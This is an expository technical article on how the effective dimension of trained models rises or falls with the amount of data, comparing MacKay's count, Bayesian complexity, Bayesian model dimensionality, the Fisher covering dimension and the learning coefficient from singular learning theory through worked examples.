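# How the effective dimension of a trained model changes with the amount of data

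## Why a model's dimension depends on how much data it has seen

The effective dimension of a trained model is the number of independent combinations of its parameters that the training data determine. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, which training sets so that the model's predictions match a collection of examples. A large neural network has billions of parameters, and a finite collection of examples cannot determine them all separately. It determines some combinations precisely, others loosely and many not at all, so the effective dimension is usually far below the parameter count and usually rises as the collection grows. The term covers several definitions from statistics, physics and machine learning, which agree in simple cases but differ for neural networks.

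### The basic terms, on a coin

A coin of unknown bias is a statistical model with one parameter, θ, the probability of heads. Suppose ten flips give seven heads and three tails. The *likelihood* of a value of θ is the probability that this value gives to the data. For these flips it is θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which is 0.0022 at θ = 0.7 and 0.0010 at θ = 0.5. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts, and training searches for parameters that make it low. A common loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, averaged over the examples. For the coin it is 0.611 per flip at θ = 0.7 and 0.693 at θ = 0.5. Developers train language models on the same kind of loss, but the model predicts the next fragment of text instead of the next flip.

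A Bayesian analysis keeps a distribution over θ instead of a single best value. The *prior* is the distribution before any flips, say uniform between 0 and 1. Multiplying it by the likelihood and rescaling gives the *posterior*, the distribution after the flips. The posterior's standard deviation is 0.13 after seven heads in ten flips and 0.014 after 700 heads in 1,000, so a hundred times the data makes the posterior roughly ten times narrower.

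How fast the posterior narrows depends on how sharply the loss curves. The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature in each direction. For a model with two parameters and the loss w₁² + 0.0001w₂², the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.0002. Moving w₁ by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by a hundredth, while moving w₂ the same distance raises it by a millionth.

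The closely related *Fisher information matrix* measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to a small parameter change. For one flip of the coin, it is the number 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is about 4.8 at θ = 0.7 and about 101 at θ = 0.01, so a shift from 1% to 2% heads is much easier to detect than a shift from 70% to 71%. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of the expected loss at the best parameters, provided that the model can represent the truth exactly.

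The last quantity is the *free energy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole dataset, averaged over its prior. Lower is better. With a uniform prior, the probability of the ten flips is 1/1,320, so the free energy is 7.2. A model that assumes the coin is fair, with no parameter to adjust, has a lower free energy of 6.9, because ten flips are too few for the better fit from an extra parameter to outweigh the free energy it adds. On 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the adjustable model does much better, with 614 against 693.

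### Why the parameter count misleads

*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) argues against parameter counting with the example of a model whose prediction is the sum of its parameters. Data can determine only that sum, so the model's effective dimension would be one whether it had two parameters or two million.

Neural networks contain the same redundancy in less obvious forms. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes out the algebra for a single neuron, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue many more cases. In the attention layers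 of a transformer, the design behind language models, the query and key matrices act only through their product, so multiplying one by any invertible matrix can be cancelled by a matching change to the other. For an attention head of width 64, this gives 64² = 4,096 directions in which the weights can move with no effect. Swapping two hidden neurons also leaves the function unchanged, but it does not lower the dimension, because it produces a separate copy of the solution rather than a direction in which the weights can move continuously. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that the Hessian of one type of ReLU network of width h has, under stated conditions, on the order of h² eigenvalues that are exactly zero, whatever the data. With GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, the guaranteed number is only on the order of h.

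Other directions change the predictions only slightly. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, give the example of fitting a decay curve with a sum of exponentials. Lowering one decay rate and raising another to compensate barely changes the curve. The data leave each individual rate almost completely undetermined but determine certain combinations of rates well. Physicists call the well-determined combinations stiff and the others sloppy. In many scientific models, the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix fall by a roughly constant factor from each combination to the next, over many orders of magnitude, so no clear line separates stiff from sloppy.

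Trained networks can have many flat directions, along which changing the weights barely affects the loss. Maddox and colleagues trained a classifier with 2,181 parameters on 1,000 points arranged in a spiral. When they moved the weights a distance of about 10 within the 500 flattest directions, the classifier still labelled every point the same way. Moving them 0.1 along the three steepest directions visibly changed its decision boundary. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), Huang, Ostrow and colleagues studied a network of 4,611 parameters that stores three bits of memory, and found its curvature concentrated in about 23 directions. The eigenvalues decreased smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, so the number of "flat" directions depends on the chosen cutoff. By moving along the flat directions towards sparser weights, they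 reached a network that still did the task perfectly when cut to 5% of its parameters. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports that most Hessian eigenvalues are also near zero in a small GPT-style language model, though on a deliberately easy text task.

The parameter count is also a poor guide to overfitting. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard image networks can fit random labels perfectly. When trained this way on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they had 90% error on new images, the same as guessing. Yet networks of the same kind predict new images well when trained on the true labels, so what a network could fit evidently does not determine what it learns. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, attributes this good performance to a soft preference for simple solutions and cites mathematical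 bounds under which a model that fits well and compresses to a small file must generalise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, are not persuaded by explanations of this type. They argue that classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, and that no theorem does the same for the simplicity of an individual model. The disagreement may be narrower than it sounds, because Wilson's bounds hold for any prior fixed in advance but are tight only when that prior favours the solutions that training finds, which is an assumption about the world. Wilson also grants that effective dimension is not itself a generalisation bound, so a low value describes a solution without guaranteeing that it predicts well.

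### Resolution: a strip that looks like a line

The possible settings of a two-parameter model can be pictured as the points on a flat strip of length 1 and width 0.01. An instrument with a precision of 0.1 can distinguish about ten positions along the strip but cannot separate its two edges, so the strip looks like a line. An instrument with a precision of 0.001 can distinguish about a thousand positions along the strip and ten across it, so the second dimension, which was always there, becomes visible.

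A dataset works like such an instrument, and its precision improves with size. Averaging n repeated noisy measurements cuts the error by a factor of √n. If a single measurement has an error of 1, 100 examples reduce it to 0.1, 10,000 to 0.01 and a million to 0.001. The strip's second dimension therefore appears near n = 10,000, where the error matches the strip's width. It appears gradually, since the two edges are one standard error apart at 10,000 examples, two at 40,000 and three at 90,000. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, likewise put the critical length at about one standard deviation. They also mention John Kerrich, who flipped a coin 10,000 times during five years of internment, which would have been just enough measurements to detect the strip's width.

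With n examples, parameters can be resolved to a precision of about 1/√n, which corresponds to about 1/n in the loss because the loss usually grows with the square of the distance from a minimum. *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension* (Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues, 2020) uses this resolution to define a model's dimension. After the Fisher matrix is normalised, only eigenvalues above about 2π/n count towards the dimension. In the paper's simulation of a small network with 55 parameters, the dimension approached 55 only when n was very large. Directions that leave the model's output unchanged, such as the rescaling of a ReLU unit, don't count at any n.

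### Change of resolution and change of solution

The strip's second dimension appeared because the measurement got finer, while the strip itself stayed the same. Similarly, in a *change of resolution*, the same trained weights look more complex because more data reveal finer differences around them. Measured complexity can also rise through a *change of solution*, in which more data lead training or the posterior to different, more complex weights.

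Linear regression shows the first almost in isolation. Maddox and colleagues fitted a model with 200 fixed wave-shaped features to up to 500 observations, added one at a time. The effective dimension computed from the Hessian rose towards a plateau. With n observations and k parameters, the data can determine at most n or k directions in such a model, whichever is smaller. The Hessian here depends on the inputs and the noise level but not on the fitted coefficients, so the effective dimension would have risen identically even if the coefficients had never changed.

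Wilson's example of the second is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows steeply with the order of each term. Suppose the true relationship is a gentle curve. With a few noisy points, bending the line improves the fit by less than it adds to the penalty, so the best fit is nearly straight. With thousands of points, the improvement outweighs the penalty, and the higher coefficients move away from zero, which changes the fitted function. The change is more abrupt in the coin example. If heads keep coming up 70% of the time, the fair-coin model has the lower free energy at ten flips, but the adjustable model has it at twenty.

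Effective dimension can rise because the measurement has a finer resolution or because training has reached a different solution. Only a change of solution can bring new behaviour, so a rise alone is not evidence that the network has learned anything new. An experimenter can separate the two effects by keeping the weights fixed while refining the probe, or by keeping the probe fixed while retraining on more data. This is easy with some measures, such as the local learning coefficient, which gauges the complexity of one particular set of weights by sampling randomly around them. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a single adjustable setting controls how closely the samples stay to those weights. An experiment that retrains at every n and also measures at the resolution of that n mixes both effects.

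### Dataset size, training time and model size

Training-set size, training time and model size often grow together in practice and are easy to confuse. Training-set size n is the number of distinct examples or tokens (the text fragments that a language model reads), training time is the number of update steps, and model size is the number of parameters. A network that takes 10,000 steps on batches of 100 examples processes a million examples, but if they all come from a pool of 1,000, n stays at 1,000. Any changes inside the network during that run are therefore not caused by more data.

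The first two axes coincide when training makes a single pass over fresh data, because n is then the number of steps multiplied by the batch size. But a checkpoint halfway through the run differs slightly from the model that full training on half the data would produce, since the optimiser may not have converged on the data used so far.

Adding parameters does not necessarily increase a model's effective dimension. Maddox and colleagues found that once image networks were large enough to fit their training data, widening them further lowered the Hessian-based dimension. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that extra width or depth strengthened the compression of the networks' internal features during training. Both results concern image networks with more parameters than they needed to fit their training data, and Wilson notes that many language models do not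 have such a surplus.

If more data can move a model from one solution to another, can anyone predict the n at which a particular capability or internal structure will appear? Could measurements of effective dimension at smaller n give any warning of it?

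## Measures that count the directions fixed by the data

Any such warning would depend on the measure of effective dimension used, and the measures can differ by more than a factor of ten on the same model at the same n. Most are based on counting the *constrained* directions, meaning the combinations of parameters that the data fix much more tightly than the prior does. They differ in how they treat directions that the data fix only partly, and in whether they describe one set of trained weights or every setting the model could take.

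### MacKay's count

The oldest of these measures comes from curve fitting. Maddox and colleagues trace it to work on splines in 1979 and to Gull, who first used it in a Bayesian setting in 1989, to reconstruct images. *Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992) introduced it to machine learning.

MacKay fitted a curve to noisy points by adding up a fixed set of basis functions (60 evenly spaced bumps, in one example), each multiplied by an adjustable weight. If the weights are free, the curve swings wildly to pass through the noise. MacKay therefore gave each weight a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The *precision* of this prior, α, is one divided by its variance, so a large α holds the weights near zero and a small α leaves them almost free.

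Consider a single direction in the space of weights, and let h be the curvature of the loss per example in that direction. Together, n examples contribute a curvature of nh. Precisions add, so the posterior has precision nh + α, and the variance shrinks from 1/α before the data to 1/(nh + α) after them. The data have therefore removed a fraction nh/(nh + α) of the prior variance. MacKay's count, γ, is the sum of these fractions over all directions:

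γ = Σ nhᵢ/(nhᵢ + α)

MacKay's formula uses the curvature of the loss summed over the whole dataset, so the eigenvalues already include a factor of n, the number of examples. Writing each eigenvalue as n times an average curvature per example shows how the count depends on the amount of data.

Suppose a single unknown quantity has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement of it has an error variance of 1, so that h = 1 and α = 1. The quantity counts as 0.5 of a parameter after one measurement, 0.9 after nine and 0.99 after 99. Multiplying the average measurement by the same fraction gives the best estimate of the quantity. If the first measurement is 6, the estimate is 3, halfway between the prior mean and the measurement.

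A cruder version counts the directions with nhᵢ ≥ α, where the data contribute at least as much curvature as the prior. A direction counts as fully determined if its fraction is at least one half and is ignored otherwise.

The soft count γ also measures how much noise a fitted model has absorbed. Statisticians estimate a variance from n points by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, because fitting the mean absorbs one unit of the noise. MacKay showed that at the most probable noise level, the model's squared errors add up to n − γ times the noise variance. A model with γ = 15 fitted to 100 points therefore has squared errors that add up to 85 times the noise variance rather than 100, however many weights it has.

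In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (1991), MacKay applied the same count to neural networks and noted that Moody had derived the same quantity while trying to predict test error. The paper also shows that if α suits the data and the large eigenvalues grow in proportion to n, the free energy is roughly the misfit plus ½(γ log(n/γ) + γ). For γ = 10 and n = 1,000, the second term is about 28. As in the coin example, an extra constrained direction therefore lowers the free energy only if it improves the fit by a few units.

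### A thousand directions

The two counts can differ substantially, for example in a model with α = 1 and 1,000 directions whose curvatures per example are hᵢ = 1/i².

| n | Soft count γ | Hard count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 147 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 785 | 1,000 |

The hard count includes every direction i for which n/i² ≥ 1, meaning every i up to √n, so a hundredfold increase in data multiplies the count by ten.

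At n = 100, the soft count γ is higher than the hard count because it includes a long tail of partly determined directions. The first ten directions contribute 7.6 to the soft count and 10 to the hard count. The tenth is exactly at the threshold and contributes 0.5 to the soft count, the twentieth contributes 0.2, and the fiftieth 0.04. Together, the 990 directions below the threshold, which the hard count leaves out, add 7.5, about half of γ.

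At a million examples, the order reverses, and the soft count is the smaller of the two. All 1,000 directions have reached the threshold, so none remain below it to add to the soft count, and many have only just reached it, so they count only in part. The soft count reaches 997 only at 100 million examples.

The gap between the hard and soft counts depends on how many directions lie near the threshold. If each curvature were a tenth of the one before, as in a very sloppy model, few directions would be near it at any n. For example, with curvatures of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, 1,000 examples give a hard count of 3 and a soft count of 2.5.

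Both counts also depend on the prior. Since n and α enter only through their ratio, widening the prior has the same effect as adding data. In the example with 1,000 directions, the soft count at n = 10,000 is 15 for α = 100, 147 for α = 1 and 785 for α = 0.01. A reported value of γ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing α. The choice of α matters less for directions that the data determine well. If nh is 100 times α for a direction, doubling α lowers its contribution only from 0.99 to 0.98.

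MacKay estimated α from the data by choosing the value that makes the data most probable. In neural networks, α corresponds to *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights during training. In his experiments, the probability that a network assigned to its training data, averaged over the prior, correlated well with its test error, but the correlation was much poorer when he forced all the weights to decay at the same rate.

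With fixed curvatures and a fixed α, every term of γ rises with n, so the growth in the table comes only from more data determining the same directions more precisely. Retraining the network at each n can also change the curvatures, which can make γ fall. Re-estimating α at each n can also make it fall.

### The count in modern networks

Maddox and colleagues reintroduced MacKay's count to deep learning in 2020. Their main experiment used ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. As they widened the network, its test loss fell, rose and fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training images, the Hessian count, which they computed from the training data alone, followed the test loss. In a second experiment, they varied both width and depth. Among networks with low training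 loss, the wide, shallow ones had higher counts and higher test loss than the deeper ones.

Computing every eigenvalue of a large network's Hessian is impractical, so the ResNet18 calculation used only 100. Each direction adds at most one to the count, which therefore could not exceed 100. The count can still be used to rank networks, but it does not estimate how many directions the data fixed.

These experiments varied the network but kept the training set the same size, so they are not evidence about growth with n. The paper varies n only in two small models: the regression with 200 wave-shaped features, and a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of 20 units and 2,000 samples drawn from its posterior. In this network too, the Hessian count rose with n, and the spread of the posterior shrank. This supports the expected growth in a toy network where the posterior could be sampled,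 but the paper does not test it in the image networks it is known for.

The paper recommended choosing the model with the lower count when two models have the same training error. Wilson later acknowledged that a low count doesn't guarantee anything about performance on new data. As the 2020 paper states, the comparison must also be between networks with the same parameterisation, because rescaling the weights changes the Hessian.

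### Rescaling and flat minima

A network with two weights shows that the Hessian's eigenvalues can change even when the function stays the same. The network multiplies a positive input by u, passes the result through a ReLU and multiplies it by v, so for positive u its output is uv times the input. Suppose the best product is 1 and the loss per example is ½(uv − 1)². The Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0 at u = v = 1, and about 100 and 0 at u = 10, v = 0.1, although both settings produce the same function.

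With n = 10 and α = 100, the first setting has nh = 20, which is below the threshold, so the hard count is zero and the soft count is 0.17. The second has nh = 1,000, so the hard count is one and the soft count is 0.91, even though the predictions and the data are the same in both settings.

MacKay's framework partly answers the objection. A Gaussian prior penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the balanced setting and about 100 for the lopsided one. The lopsided setting is therefore much less probable, and training with weight decay would move away from it. The objection is stronger when developers train a network without such a penalty and choose an α afterwards to compute the count.

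A similar problem arises in cosmology, where parameters have different units. Handley and Lemos (2019), in *Quantifying dimensionality*, object to counting the small eigenvalues of a posterior's covariance matrix there, because changing one parameter's unit changes the eigenvalues and therefore how many fall below a cutoff. One of their remedies is to normalise the parameters by the prior. MacKay's derivation already does this by stretching the axes until the prior is equally wide in every direction. This removes the dependence on units, but not the difference in count between two settings of a network that lie at different distances from the prior's centre.

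A more basic difficulty is that the Hessian gives a quadratic approximation to the loss. MacKay expected this approximation to improve with more data, as the posterior becomes Gaussian. It does improve when every change in the parameters changes the predictions, but neural networks have redundant parameters, so some changes leave the predictions the same.

For example, suppose the loss per example in some direction is w⁴. Its second derivative at the minimum is zero, so γ and the hard count treat the direction as undetermined at every n, even though the data do determine it. The total loss nw⁴ reaches 1 when w is n^(−1/4), so 10,000 examples confine w to within roughly 0.1 of zero.

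The formula for γ also stops making sense when some curvature eigenvalues are negative, which can happen if training stops short of a minimum. With α = 1, a direction with nh = −0.9 would contribute −9 parameters.

### Counting from the posterior

Some measures use samples from the posterior instead of the Hessian. Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed one, the *Bayesian complexity*, in 2002. To compute it, one draws many parameter settings from the posterior and finds the misfit of each, defined as minus twice the log-likelihood. The complexity is the average misfit of these samples minus the misfit at a central point, usually the posterior mean. If the data fix many directions, a typical sample is slightly off-centre in each of them and fits noticeably worse than the centre. Directions that do not affect the predictions do not change the misfit, so they add nothing to the complexity.

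*Measuring the effective complexity of cosmological models* (Kunz, Trotta and Parkinson, 2006) works out the case of a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. In this case, each direction contributes 1/(1 + σᵢ²), where σᵢ is the measurement error in that direction as a fraction of the prior width. Since σᵢ² equals α/(nhᵢ), the sum is MacKay's γ. It depends on n through the measurement error, which shrinks as data accumulate.

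To test the measure, they generated ten points with very little noise from a polynomial with six coefficients, then fitted polynomials with more and more coefficients. The probability of the data under the model peaked at six coefficients, but the Bayesian complexity kept rising to about ten, the number of points. With only four points, the complexity stopped rising at four. With ten much noisier points, it levelled off below six. The measure therefore gives the number of parameters that the data can fix, which can be larger or smaller than the number needed to describe the true function.

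The same thing happened with real data. Kunz and colleagues fitted a seven-parameter model of the universe to observations of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The complexity was 6.2 with the first year of data from the WMAP satellite, along with other measurements, and 6.9 with three years of WMAP data. Because the model stayed the same, this increase was mainly a change of resolution. The data could now fix essentially all seven parameters, yet they were 48 times as probable under a six-parameter model that left out the curvature of space.

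Whether a parameter counts also depends on the prior. Kunz and colleagues give the example of the universe's total energy density, which observations at the time fixed at 1 with an uncertainty of about 0.02, in units where 1 means that space is flat. If the prior allows anything from 0 to 2, the data constrain the density well. If a theory predicts a value within 0.00001 of 1, the same observations add almost no information, and the parameter does not count.

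Handley and Lemos found that the Bayesian complexity can depend heavily on the choice of centre. They applied it to data from the SH0ES project, which essentially measures one number, the expansion rate of the universe. Their model described this rate through six other parameters. With the posterior's peak as the centre, the complexity was a sensible 0.96, but with the mean it was −40. The data left most of the six parameters undetermined, so their means reflected the prior, and the expansion rate computed from those means fitted the data badly.

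### Bayesian model dimensionality

Handley and Lemos's alternative is the *Bayesian model dimensionality*, which is twice the variance of the log-likelihood over the posterior and needs no central point. As they acknowledge, other statisticians had discussed the formula before, and some had considered it less numerically stable than the Bayesian complexity. Handley and Lemos found it more stable in their cosmological tests. For SH0ES, the model dimensionality was 0.93.

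A short calculation shows why a variance can count dimensions. Suppose the posterior is Gaussian in d directions and the prior is flat across it. Let zᵢ be the distance of a sample from the peak along direction i, measured in posterior standard deviations. The log-likelihood of the sample is then

log L = log L_max − ½(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²)

Under the posterior, the zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The mean of zᵢ² is 1 and the mean of zᵢ⁴ is 3, so each square has variance 3 − 1 = 2, and the sum has variance 2d. The factor of ½ in front of the sum divides the variance by four, which leaves d/2. Doubling this gives d.

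The calculation also shows why the Bayesian complexity equals d in this case. The sum has a mean of d, so a typical sample's log-likelihood is d/2 below the peak, and the complexity is twice that difference.

The measure uses only the values of the log-likelihood, so relabelling or rescaling the parameters does not affect it, provided the prior changes with them. It also counts the w⁴ direction, which the Hessian misses. With a wide prior, the variance of the log-likelihood along this direction is ¼ at any reasonably large n, so the direction counts as half a dimension, twice its learning coefficient (a quantity from the theory of models with redundant parameters).

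The number of examples, n, affects the dimensionality only through the posterior, which narrows as n grows. Handley and Lemos make this connection more explicit by raising the likelihood to a power β, analogous to an inverse temperature in physics. They show that the dimensionality is twice the rate at which the average log-likelihood rises with β. Setting β = 2 has the same effect on the posterior as seeing every example twice, so β behaves like an amount of data. The learning capacity, a related measure, uses n itself in place of β.

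In larger applications, the results matched what physicists expected. Data from the Planck satellite constrained about 16 of 21 parameters, and the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies, constrained about 14 of 26. The two models share six parameters. Handley and Lemos added the dimensionalities of the separate datasets and subtracted that of the combined data to estimate that both datasets constrain four of these six. The Bayesian complexity, centred on the point of maximum likelihood, gave an overlap of 7.5, which is more than the six parameters the models share.

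But the measure can mislead when the posterior is far from Gaussian. If a single parameter has a flat prior and its posterior is constant inside an interval and zero outside it, the dimensionality is 0, however narrow the interval, because the log-likelihood is the same at every sample. A Cauchy posterior, which has very long tails, has a dimensionality of 6.6, although it also describes one parameter. A neural network's posterior may contain flat valleys and several separate peaks, so its dimensionality need not correspond to a number of directions.

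Partly determined directions also contribute less to the dimensionality than to γ if the prior and the likelihood peak at the same value. Each direction then contributes the square of its contribution to γ, so one that adds 0.5 to γ adds 0.25 to the dimensionality. In the example with 1,000 directions and n = 100, the dimensionality is 7.4, compared with a soft count of 15 and a hard count of 10.

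The main practical obstacle is sampling from the posterior. Cosmologists can do this thoroughly for models with a few dozen parameters, but it is much harder for a network with billions of weights. If the sampler stays near one solution, the resulting measure describes only the region around that solution.

### Counting boxes

Berezniuk and colleagues measured the size of a whole model instead of the sharpness of one posterior. Their measure, the *Fisher covering dimension*, adapts a method for finding the dimension of fractals, in which one covers a shape with boxes of side ε and divides the logarithm of the number of boxes by the logarithm of 1/ε. A square of side 1 needs 100 boxes of side 0.1, so its dimension is log 100/log 10 = 2.

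In fractal geometry, the dimension is the limit as the boxes shrink to nothing. Berezniuk and colleagues stop at the resolution of n examples, a side of about 1/√n. For the strip of length 1 and width 0.01, this gives a dimension of 1 at n = 100, where ten boxes cover it. At a million examples, covering it takes 10,000 boxes of side 0.001, so the dimension is log 10,000/log 1,000, or 1.33. At a trillion examples, it is still only 1.67. Because ratios of logarithms change slowly, this measure can remain well below the true dimension long after the data have resolved every direction.

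For a statistical model, the Fisher matrix supplies the distances. Berezniuk and colleagues rescale it so that its eigenvalues average 1 across the parameter space, and write the result as F̂. They then define

dimension = 2 log(average of √det(I + (n/2π)F̂)) / log(n/2π)

where I is the identity matrix and the average runs over all parameter settings. If F̂ is the same everywhere, a direction with eigenvalue f contributes log(1 + nf/2π)/log(n/2π). The contribution is close to 1 when f is 1 and close to 0 when f is far below 2π/n.

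The formula can give very different results from MacKay's count. If the values 1/i² from the earlier example are the eigenvalues of the original Fisher matrix, it gives about 110, 300 and 550 at n = 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, while MacKay's count gives 15, 147 and 785. The rescaling multiplies every eigenvalue by about 600, which raises the dimension at small n, and the logarithms slow its growth. Because the formula divides by the average eigenvalue, rescaling all the parameters uniformly doesn't change the result, but rescaling some relative to others can.

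Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2020), in *The power of quantum neural networks*, used a modified version to compare quantum and ordinary neural networks with up to 100 parameters. They replaced n with n/log n times a constant γ (unrelated to MacKay's γ), which let them prove a bound on the gap between training and test error. They also proved that, as n grows, the dimension tends to the largest rank (number of nonzero eigenvalues) of the Fisher matrix. With 40 parameters, their quantum network had the highest dimension at every n tested, because its Fisher eigenvalues were more evenly spread.

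Abbas and colleagues computed these values from 100 random sets of weights. The covering dimension therefore describes what a type of network could represent, before any training. Increasing n only makes the boxes smaller, so the measure cannot detect a change in the solution that training finds. Several experiments have used a local version that can detect such a change, because it evaluates the Fisher matrix only at the trained weights.

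### Why the dimension can fall

The effective dimension can fall as the amount of data grows. Abbas and colleagues illustrate this with a narrow ribbon wound into a flat spiral. At low resolution, the gaps between the turns are invisible, and the spiral looks like a two-dimensional disc. At medium resolution, the gaps appear, and the spiral looks like a one-dimensional line. At high resolution, the ribbon's width becomes visible, and the spiral looks two-dimensional again.

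For example, if the disc has a diameter of 1, the turns a spacing of 0.1 and the ribbon a width of 0.001, the ribbon is about 7.9 long. At n = 100, the boxes have side 0.1 and are too large to separate the turns. Covering the spiral takes about 79 of them, as many as it takes to cover the whole disc, and the dimension is 1.9. At n = 1 million, the boxes have side 0.001, the same as the ribbon's width, so a single row of about 7,900 covers it and the dimension falls to 1.3. At n = 1 trillion, the boxes have side 0.000001, so many fit across the ribbon and the dimension rises to 1.65.

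In a statistical model, parameter settings that are far apart can make almost the same predictions. Distinguishing them takes a large dataset, which may show that the model's predictions follow a simpler pattern than they first appeared to.

The spiral illustrates box counting in general better than it illustrates the formula with the Fisher matrix. That matrix measures distances locally, along the ribbon, so it doesn't capture how close the next turn is. The formula's value can still decrease as n grows, because the logarithm contains an extra identity matrix. For a model with 100 equal eigenvalues, the value is 102 at n = 100 and 100 at n = 10,000. Abbas and colleagues caution that the geometric interpretation holds only when n is large enough, and they checked their comparisons over a wide range of n.

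The measured dimension can therefore fall because of the model's geometry, a different prior, the formula itself, or retraining that reached a simpler solution. The table shows what each measure requires and where n appears in it.

| Measure | What it needs | What it counts | How n enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacKay's γ | Hessian eigenvalues at one set of weights; a prior precision α | The fraction of prior variance that the data remove, summed over directions | Multiplies each curvature hᵢ |
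| Hard eigenvalue count | The same | Directions with nhᵢ ≥ α | Lowers the threshold for hᵢ to α/n |
| Bayesian complexity | Posterior samples; a choice of central point | How much worse a typical sample fits than the centre | Narrows the posterior |
| Bayesian model dimensionality | Posterior samples | Twice the variance of the log-likelihood | Narrows the posterior |
| Fisher covering dimension | The Fisher matrix across the whole parameter space | Boxes needed to cover the model, on a logarithmic scale | Sets the side of the boxes at about 1/√n |

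## The learning coefficient and models with redundant parameters

The w⁴ directions that Hessian counts miss arise easily in neural networks. Suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and the correct output is always zero. The loss is then proportional to u²v², which equals w⁴ along the line u = v = w.

Statisticians call a model *regular* if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher matrix never has a zero eigenvalue. Any other model is *singular*. Neural networks are singular because they have redundant parameters. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from 2001 onwards, measures the complexity of singular models by volume instead of curvature.

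### Measuring complexity by volume

Let ε be an allowed excess loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of all the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. In the simplest cases, this volume follows a power law for small ε:

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*. For the loss w², the values of w with loss within ε of the minimum run from −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For w⁴, they run from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval's length tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02, but shrinks the second's only from 0.63 to 0.2.

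When directions contribute separate terms to the loss, their learning coefficients add. A direction that never changes the loss adds nothing to λ. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so 2λ can be compared with a dimension. The curvatures of the loss affect only the constant c.

When parameters multiply each other in the loss, the volume can include a logarithm. For the loss u²v², with u and v between −1 and 1, the volume is 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent is 1/2, but the logarithm makes the volume shrink a little more slowly than ε^(1/2). In general, the power law is multiplied by (log 1/ε)^(m − 1), where the whole number m is the *multiplicity*. The multiplicity is 2 for u²v² at the origin and 1 in every regular model.

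The loss in this definition is the expected loss on new data, so λ does not grow with n, but it does depend on what the correct answers are. A *deep linear network* multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, with no other operation between them. With two 10 × 10 matrices, it has 200 weights, but its output depends only on their product, which has 100 entries. A formula for λ in such networks, published by Miki Aoyagi in 2024, gives λ = 50 if the correct product has full rank, equivalent to a dimension of 100. If the correct product is zero, it gives 37.5, equivalent to a dimension of 75, because two small matrices have an even smaller product.

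### Bounds from the Hessian

Exact values like these are rare. The only known general method, resolution of singularities, comes from algebraic geometry and is far too laborious for most networks. The Hessian still provides bounds. If a model has d parameters and its Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues at a minimum, then

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4

A direction with curvature contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient, because the quadratic term outweighs all higher ones close to the minimum. In a direction without curvature, the loss cannot begin with a cubic term, since it would then drop below the minimum on one side. The loss therefore rises at most as fast as w⁴, and the direction contributes at most 1/4.

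For the two 10 × 10 matrices with a full-rank product, r is 100, so λ must be between 50 and 75, and its true value is 50. If both matrices are zero, the Hessian is zero, so λ must be between 0 and 50, and its true value is 37.5. The bounds are much less useful for a network with a million parameters and 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues, where λ could be anything from 500 to 250,250. Computed eigenvalues are also rarely exactly zero, so r depends on a cutoff, as the hard eigenvalue count does.

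### Watanabe's free energy formula

After n examples, the posterior density at a parameter setting has fallen by a factor of about e^(n × excess loss) relative to the best setting. An excess loss of 5/n therefore reduces it about 150-fold. The settings that still matter occupy a volume of roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Since the free energy is minus the logarithm of a probability averaged over the prior, this shrinking volume adds λ log n to it. Watanabe's theorem gives the full formula:

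F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

The first term is the misfit, n times the average training loss at the best parameters w₀. The second is the penalty for having to locate good parameters within the prior. It grows much more slowly than the misfit, by 0.69λ each time the data double. The third term is zero when m = 1 and otherwise lowers the free energy slightly. It is negligible only at very large n. For u²v² at n = 10,000, the second term adds 4.6 and the third subtracts 2.2.

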